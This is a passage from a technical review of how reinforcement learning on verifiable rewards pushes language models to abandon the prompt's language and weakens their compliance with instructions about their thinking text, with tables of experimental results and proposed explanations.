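| Japanese | 86.2 → 2.3 (+45.4) | 97.0 → 96.4 (+6.6) | 96.5 → 95.8 (+7.5) |
| Korean | 93.7 → 14.3 (+39.9) | 90.5 → 82.4 (+14.5) | 96.7 → 94.3 (+3.5) |
| Thai | 81.7 → 1.4 (+27.2) | 94.2 → 84.1 (+16.3) | 87.2 → 8.3 (+31.7) |
| Ukrainian | 75.8 → 0.3 (+37.8) | 82.9 → 0.3 (+17.1) | 98.8 → 99.3 (+4.9) |

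In seven of the fifteen runs, less than 15% of the words were still in the prompt's language at the end. In the other eight, more than 82% were. The language alone doesn't predict the outcome, since Llama lost Ukrainian and kept Thai while Qwen did the reverse.

Llama switched from Ukrainian to English between about steps 100 and 250, and its accuracy jumped over the same steps. The paper explains this as a feedback loop. The model occasionally samples an English solution, which is correct more often than a Ukrainian one, so GRPO makes English more likely and the next batch contains more of it. Training with a sampling temperature of 0.8 instead of 1 kept 81% of the words in Ukrainian without any language reward, which fits the explanation because less random sampling would produce English less often.

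Harder problems can start the same loop. After 2,000 steps on Korean GSM8K alone, Qwen still wrote 94.0% of its words in Korean, compared with 14.5% when the experimenters mixed in harder problems. The drift also affected prompts unlike those in training. On general-knowledge questions in Korean, the model trained on GSM8K alone wrote 71.6% of its words in Korean, while the one trained on the harder mixture wrote 23.4%.

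In one run, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, a model taken straight from its SFT stage, wrote about 82% of its words in Korean before RL and 0.2% afterwards, while its accuracy rose from 12.8% to 71.1%. A habit present after SFT can therefore disappear almost completely during RL that doesn't explicitly target it, if dropping it raises the reward enough.

### What it costs to keep the language

Let $p$ be a model's accuracy when it reasons in the prompt's language and $q$ its accuracy when it reasons in English. If a response entirely in the prompt's language earns a bonus of $\lambda$, the expected rewards are $p+\lambda$ and $q$, so switching to English pays only if

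$$q-p>\lambda$$

Without a language bonus, any advantage for English is enough to make the model switch to it. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* used a bonus of $\lambda=0.5$, equivalent to 50 percentage points of accuracy. Before training, Llama solved 54% of the Ukrainian problems and 80% of the English originals, so the bonus was larger than English's 26-point advantage and should have prevented the switch. It did, but it also reduced accuracy.

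| Training on Ukrainian GSM8K | Words in Ukrainian | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 82.9% | 53.8% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 0.3% | 70.9% |
| Bonus proportional to Ukrainian words | 81.6% | 62.5% |
| Fixed bonus for mostly Ukrainian responses | 85.0% | 62.1% |
| Discarding mostly English responses | 88.0% | 63.8% |

The corrected models still improved, but they gained only about half as much as the model that switched to English.

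Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Beyond English*, found a smaller drop in performance in a much broader study of nine models and eleven training languages. They compared rewarding models for reasoning in the prompt's language with rewarding them for reasoning in English. Where both rewards controlled the language, the English reward led to scores that were 1.3 to 4.1 points higher on average, depending on the model. The difference was larger for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili, and was 6.6 points when a model trained on all eleven languages at once. These figures don't compare either reward with a reward for correctness alone, so they aren't directly comparable with the Ukrainian results.

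After training with the prompt-language reward, models reasoned in the training language in 94.9% of responses to prompts in that language. But training on a single language did not reliably teach models to reason in the language of the prompt. When prompted in languages they hadn't trained on, these models reasoned in their training language 51.0% of the time and in the prompt's language 35.0% of the time. Models trained on all eleven languages consistently reasoned in the prompt's language, even when they hadn't trained on it.

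The reward also needs some reasoning in the target language to reinforce, so Dobler and colleagues used it only where at least 2.5% of a model's initial reasoning was already in that language. The Qwen3 base models met this condition, but most of the post-trained Qwen3 models met it only for Chinese. Post-training had apparently almost eliminated those models' reasoning in the other languages, although the comparison can't separate the effects of SFT and RL.

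RL does not always favour English either. Qwen3-4B-Base initially reasoned in Chinese on 51.1% of Chinese prompts and in English on 24.0%. After training on Chinese prompts with a reward for English reasoning, it used Chinese 90.2% of the time and English 2.8%. A model that starts with a mixture can settle on the language it already uses most, even when the reward includes a bonus for using another.

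### Language drift in thinking and in answers

Most of these experiments don't involve an explicit instruction. In the translated GSM8K runs, the sample prompt asks in Korean for a step-by-step solution but doesn't tell the model to reason in Korean. The model's habit of replying in the language of the prompt faded, but that habit could be weaker than compliance with a direct request.

*Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) comes closer, because it tracks how well Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct follows prompts about the language of its thinking during RL. The model gradually shifted to reasoning only in English. In a run without language constraints, 47% of responses were in English and 42% in Chinese in the first pass over the data, and by the second pass 83% were in English. The decline in compliance with explicit prompts is evidence that an instruction about thinking can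 lose its effect during RL, but showing that it faded faster than an instruction about the answer would require the same measurement on answers.

The translated GSM8K runs offer some evidence against a difference in how fast the two fade. The experimenters measured language over the whole output, and in the collapsed responses they describe, both the reasoning and the final answer were in English. But these models wrote their reasoning and answer as one continuous text, so a switch at the start could easily carry through to the end. A reasoning model could more naturally switch back after it closes its thinking text and begins addressing the user.

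## Why might thinking text lose instruction control first?

RL can make models less likely to follow an explicit instruction about their thinking text, at least when the instruction names a language. In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) told models to think in each of eleven languages. Some were distilled models, which had learned to reason by SFT on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Others, called Skywork-OR1, came from a different team that had trained the 7- and 32-billion-parameter distilled models further by RL on mathematics and code. The table gives the percentage of thinking texts in the requested language.

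| Questions | 7B, distilled | 7B, after RL | 32B, distilled | 32B, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 48.5 | 27.6 | 46.3 | 32.9 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 44.4 | 23.7 | 42.3 | 32.8 |
| Primary-school mathematics (MGSM) | 79.3 | 72.8 | 94.0 | 83.1 |

Compliance is lower after RL in all six comparisons. But Qi and colleagues weren't studying forgetting, and they didn't test instructions about the language of the answer, so it is unclear whether thinking text loses instruction control first. If it does, there are at least five possible explanations, which make different predictions.

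| Explanation | Change during RL | Instructions hit hardest |
|---|---|---|
| Little training data | None, because the gap exists beforehand | Any that SFT never applied to thinking |
| Practice only for answers | Answers hold up while thinking text drifts | Formats that no checker reads |
| More tokens in the thinking text | Thinking text drifts further the longer it is | All kinds alike |
| A hardened opening | Compliance falls as the usual opening takes over | Those that the usual opening breaks |
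| A cost in accuracy | Compliance falls where it lowers the reward | Those that make problems harder to solve |

### Little training on instructions about thinking

SFT may never have taught models to apply instructions to their thinking text. Puerto, Li and colleagues point out in *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* (2026) that instruction data generally concern the final answer. On IFEval's checks, Qwen3-8B scored 87% on its answers and 39% on its thinking text. Some of the 39% is probably accidental, since long thinking text easily contains a required keyword or exceeds a minimum length.

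If missing data is the cause, supplying it should help. Kwon and colleagues edited GPT-OSS-20B's own reasoning to comply with instructions, for example by deleting every comma or capitalising every letter. SFT on 238 such examples raised compliance in thinking text from 11% to 27%, while accuracy fell from 77% to 73%. Compliance rose from zero to 35% for the capitals instruction, 14% for the closing disclaimer and 9% for JSON. After another 715 examples, overall compliance reached 44% and accuracy fell to 68%, which Kwon and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

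The model trained on the same six types of instruction that the test uses, so it may have learned only those six. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026), in a research note for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, checked for wider effects by scoring four models on a different set of instructions. Their average compliance rose from 2.9% to 8.8% after SFT on 240 examples of the six types. Leaving out the one instruction that closely matched the training data reduced the gain only from 5.9 points to 5.0.

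Puerto and colleagues got much more transfer in one model. They trained on 1,000 primary-school problems whose thinking text followed an instruction about format, style or type of reasoning, such as writing a bullet-point plan or imitating Albert Einstein. The data included none of IFEval's instruction types, yet Qwen3-8B's IFEval score in thinking text rose from 39% to 76%. The same method raised the score of the 14-billion-parameter Phi 4 only from 42% to 47%, so a shortage of examples may not be the main obstacle in every model.

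Qwen3-8B's score in its *answers* fell from 87% to 47% during this training. Puerto and colleagues suspect overfitting to a small data set. The fall also suggests that compliance in one part of the output doesn't automatically support compliance in the other. An explanation based on data depends on this being true.

Nishimura-Gasparian takes such quick gains as a sign that the ability was already present. That is compatible with missing data, because ordinary instruction data can teach a model to avoid commas without teaching it that the rule may apply to its thinking. But the gains would also be quick if RL had suppressed an ability that SFT had taught. To distinguish these explanations, a developer could run the same brief SFT on the checkpoint from just before RL. If that checkpoint starts equally low and improves equally fast, RL did not suppress the ability.

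If missing SFT data caused the gap, the gap would already be at full size when SFT ends, and RL would not change it. Missing data therefore can't explain the drops in the language comparisons, where the distilled models followed between 42% and 94% of the instructions before further RL. At most, too little SFT data could leave compliance weak enough for something else to remove.

### Practice that only the answer gets

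Mathematics verifiers incidentally train a model to follow some instructions in its answer text, such as the instruction to box the final answer in *DeepSeek-R1*. The thinking text usually gets no such practice beyond its opening and closing markers.

DeepSeek-R1's scores on Kwon and colleagues' benchmark seem to support this. RL had rewarded R1 for the share of words in its thinking text that were in a target language, and R1 scored perfectly on language but zero on JSON and capitals. However, Qi and colleagues report that R1's 32-billion-parameter distilled version almost always thought in English when asked for French, and that R1 had the same problem. The two teams used different prompts and questions, so the perfect score may depend on which ones were used. Rewarding a target language also doesn't necessarily teach a model to obey a request for some other language.

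Answers also get only narrow practice at following instructions. Putting a number in a box has little in common with avoiding commas. Once every response in a group boxes its answer, the format no longer affects which responses get higher rewards, and it contributes to the gradient again only when a response occasionally fails to box its answer.

Wei and colleagues also required a boxed answer, so their models had this practice. The practice could explain why their IFEval scores rose after RL on mathematics. But the models may have improved because they learned to answer the question and stop, and their compliance on MathIF barely changed.

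A developer could test this explanation by changing which text must follow a format during RL. In one run, a judge model would accept the final answer in any form. In another, the verifier would also require a fixed line at the end of the thinking text. If practice protects compliance, answers should lose some of their advantage in the first run, and thinking text should keep following instructions better in the second, even instructions that the verifier doesn't check. If missing SFT data caused the gap instead, removing the answer format would not change it.

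### More tokens in the thinking text

An outcome reward gives every token in a response the same advantage. In a correct response with 5,000 thinking tokens and 200 answer tokens, the thinking text therefore gets 25 times as much total weight in the update as the answer. If most of what RL changes is unrelated to instructions, the thinking text might drift further than the answer because it receives more of the update.

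Algorithms average over tokens in different ways. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) sets two of them side by side. Let a group contain $G$ responses, and let response $i$ have $|y_i|$ tokens and advantage $A_i$. Leaving aside the limits on large updates, the weight of each token in response $i$ is

$$\text{GRPO:}\;\; \frac{A_i}{G\,|y_i|}\qquad\qquad \text{DAPO:}\;\; \frac{A_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{G}|y_j|}$$

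GRPO averages token losses within each response first, so every response has the same total weight at a given advantage. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, instead averages over all the tokens in the group. *HISPO* (2026) points out that this gives longer-than-average responses more total weight than GRPO does, and shorter ones less.

Both formulas give every token in the example response the same weight, so the ratio within it stays at 25 to 1. The formulas differ in how they weight responses relative to each other. Suppose the group contains a second correct response, with 1,000 thinking tokens and 200 answer tokens. The table shows how the two correct responses divide their combined weight, scaled to add up to 2.

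| Averaging | Long response, thinking | Long response, answer | Short response, thinking | Short response, answer | Share going to answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 10% |
| DAPO | 1.56 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 6% |

Under GRPO, most of the weight on answer tokens comes from the short response. DAPO gives the two answers equal weight, but most of the total weight falls on the long response's thinking. Answers get only a small share under both methods.

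Length normalisation can also change how long the thinking text becomes. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, show that GRPO's division by length strengthens updates from short correct responses and weakens the penalty on long wrong ones. Each token in a wrong response of 5,200 tokens gets less than a quarter of the penalty it would get in a response of 1,200 tokens, so there is less pressure to keep wrong responses short. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, wrong responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base tended to be longer than correct ones during GRPO, though harder problems could also produce that pattern. Longer thinking text would make up an even larger share of the update. Fu and colleagues found that forcing a model to think for longer lowered compliance even with fixed weights, so some of the lost compliance could come from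 length itself.

However, counting tokens exaggerates the imbalance. A token's push on its own score is proportional to one minus its probability, so a token with a probability of 99.9% contributes almost nothing. Effects unrelated to the reward also point in many directions and partly cancel. If each token gave an independent random push, 25 times as many tokens would produce a total only five times as large. And because the thinking and the answer use the same weights, an update from thinking tokens can also change the answer.

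The changes Wei and colleagues measured don't follow the token count either. On AIME problems, RL on mathematics changed Qwen3-8B-Base's next-token probabilities by a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.596 at the first token. The average was 0.022 across the long middle of the response and 0.036 in its last 5%. Equal weight per token doesn't explain why the first token changed so much more than the rest, or why the ending changed more than the middle. The middle's changes are still large in total, since a thousand tokens at 0.022 add up to 22. These were base models that may not have separated thinking from answers, so the comparison is only indirect.

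A cleaner test would be to repeat the same RL run with the loss on answer tokens multiplied by 25. If token share is the cause, compliance in answers should fall about as fast as compliance in thinking text. The other explanations give no strong reason to expect that.

### A hardened opening

RL may make one way of starting the thinking text so likely that instructions can no longer override it. This is the same effect as in the constructed example of openings, but at the tokens just after the marker that begins the thinking text. An instruction can have as strong an influence as before and still fail because the default has become much stronger.

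Wei and colleagues found the largest change at the first response token in every combination of model, training task and benchmark. On AIME, the change at the first token was 9.8 to 106.7 times as large as the change in the middle of the response. The ratios were 9.8 and 19.0 for the two runs of RL on mathematics, and the highest ratios came from RL on instructions.

RL mostly reordered options that the base model already ranked highly. Wei and colleagues examined the 10% of positions where the probabilities had changed most, and found that the trained model's top choice was among the base model's top three 89% to 99% of the time. The first token could change more. After RL on mathematics, Qwen3-8B-Base's most likely opening on AIME was one that had an average probability of only 4.5% before RL. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's most likely opening was the same before and after RL, with a probability of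 39.4% before.

PPO and GRPO can favour common openings because they limit how much a single batch can raise a token's probability, often to a 20% relative increase. *DAPO* gives the example of a rewarded token with a probability of 0.01, which that batch stops reinforcing once it reaches 0.012. A token at 0.9 would have to reach 1.08 to hit its limit, so the limit never affects it. The limit only slows the growth of rarer alternatives, since a token that starts at 0.01 and rises by 20% per batch would pass 0.5 after 22 batches. DeepSeek-AI set the limit so loosely in R1's first RL stage that it would hardly have mattered there.

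#### "Okay" at the start of thinking

Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, measured how strong the default is in finished reasoning models. Without instructions about its thinking, Qwen3-32B had a 99.89% probability of starting its thinking text with "Okay", and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think had a 99.52% probability. Nearly all the remaining probability was on "Alright". With such instructions, the probabilities of "Okay" were still 99.40% and 98.48%.

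The instructions made openings other than "Okay" and "Alright" more likely, but these openings remained rare. Their combined probability was below 0.01% without the instructions and rose to 0.16% in Qwen and 0.23% in OLMo with them, an increase of at least 16-fold and 23-fold. On four tasks where the first token can break the instruction, such as writing in capitals or numbering each sentence, the average probability of a compliant opening stayed below 0.25% in both models. About 98% of the failed responses broke the instruction at the first token.

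The ability to follow instructions in thinking text seems to be weakly expressed rather than erased, since Van Deventer and colleagues also found that compliance partly returns when the thinking text begins differently. A third model, GLM-5.2, also fits the pattern. Its most common opening, "The question", fell from 77.7% of responses to 30.0% when it received an instruction, and its average compliance across eight tasks was 50.0%, compared with 7.8% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for OLMo. However, GLM-5.2 is a far larger model, so its flexible opening may not explain its higher compliance.

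A hardened opening can't explain every failure. Starting with "Okay" doesn't break an instruction to avoid some other word. Across twelve models, scores on six tasks that add something to the text or change its style had an average correlation of 0.61 with one another, but −0.29 with scores on two avoidance tasks. A hardened opening also doesn't explain failures to follow instructions about the end of the thinking text. Before its extra SFT, GPT-OSS-20B never added the closing disclaimer that Kwon and colleagues asked for, though a model can add one whatever its first word is. In one response that Nishimura-Gasparian describes, GPT-OSS-120B put a required phrase at the start of its thinking but left it out at the end.

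Van Deventer and colleagues tested only finished models, which is the larger gap in the evidence. SFT on reasoning examples that all begin with "Okay" could produce the same default before RL starts. Wei and colleagues measured the change during RL, but they used base models and measured it at the start of the whole response.

Measuring how the thinking text opens at each checkpoint would largely show which explanation is right. If RL strengthens the default opening, "Okay" should become more likely during RL, while an instruction should still multiply the odds of a compliant opening by about the same factor. Compliance should fall most for instructions that the default opening violates immediately, such as writing in capitals or in another language, and hardly at all for an instruction to end with a disclaimer. A shift caused by token share would affect both kinds of instruction.

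### A cost in accuracy

If following an instruction about thinking text makes a model solve fewer problems, RL favours the responses that ignore it. The most direct evidence of such a drop in accuracy comes from instructions about which language to think in. When Qi and colleagues made the distilled 32-billion-parameter model think almost entirely in the requested languages, compliance on AIME rose from 46.3% to 97.9% and accuracy fell from 25.5% to 17.0%. About half the responses switched language, so if accuracy stayed the same in the others, it fell by about 16 points in those that switched. On primary-school problems, the same change raised accuracy slightly, from 70.2% to 71.7%. Thinking in the requested language seems to reduce accuracy mainly on problems that are hard for the model.

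For other kinds of instruction, the evidence is much weaker. Kwon and colleagues compared compliance in thinking text with accuracy across the five sets of questions in their benchmark, so each model's correlation is based on only five points. The correlation was positive in all six models and averaged 0.784, meaning that models complied less on the harder sets. This may be partly because harder questions lead to longer thinking. Adjusting for length lowered the correlation from 0.863 to 0.335 in Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking and from 0.387 to 0.101 in DeepSeek-R1, but barely changed it in three other models.

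This relation compares easy questions with hard ones, while GRPO compares responses to the *same* question, so the relation doesn't show whether complying makes a response less accurate. Compliance could fall as questions get harder without affecting whether a given response is correct. In Wei and colleagues' pooled results, compliant and non-compliant responses were correct about equally often, which suggests that the average loss of accuracy from complying may be close to zero.

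Extra training on instructions about thinking often lowers accuracy, but the drop isn't a reliable measure of how compliance affects reasoning either. In Puerto and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MathIF problems fell from 41% to 17% as compliance in its thinking text rose. They report a correlation of −0.65 between the two, but the losses in accuracy don't closely follow the gains in compliance. On the same benchmark, the 14-billion-parameter Phi 4 lost 17 points of accuracy and gained 11 in compliance, while Qwen lost 24 and gained 25. SFT on 1,000 rewritten solutions to easy problems could itself damage mathematical reasoning, whether or not the model then follows instructions. Nishimura-Gasparian's smaller data sets had mixed effects on accuracy.

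The reward can work against compliance only if the model sometimes complies during training, and it rarely will if no prompt contains an instruction about thinking text, as may be the case in ordinary RL data. Language is a partial exception, because a model may switch languages without being told to, and RL then rewards whichever language works better. But if Skywork-OR1's training prompts were mostly English problems with no instruction about language, the model would rarely have thought in Thai or Swahili, and RL would have had almost no chance to penalize it for doing so. A stronger habit of starting in English would then explain the falls in compliance more easily than lower accuracy in those languages would.

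If RL reduces compliance because complying lowers accuracy, a developer should be able to predict which instructions will be affected most by estimating the loss of accuracy before RL begins. For each instruction, the developer would sample many responses to the same problems and compare the accuracy of those that comply with that of those that don't. RL on prompts containing these instructions should then reduce compliance most where complying lowers accuracy most. Compliance with an instruction to add a closing disclaimer should survive, because the disclaimer comes after the reasoning is finished. If the RL prompts contain no such instructions, the estimates should predict little or nothing about which kinds of compliance decline.
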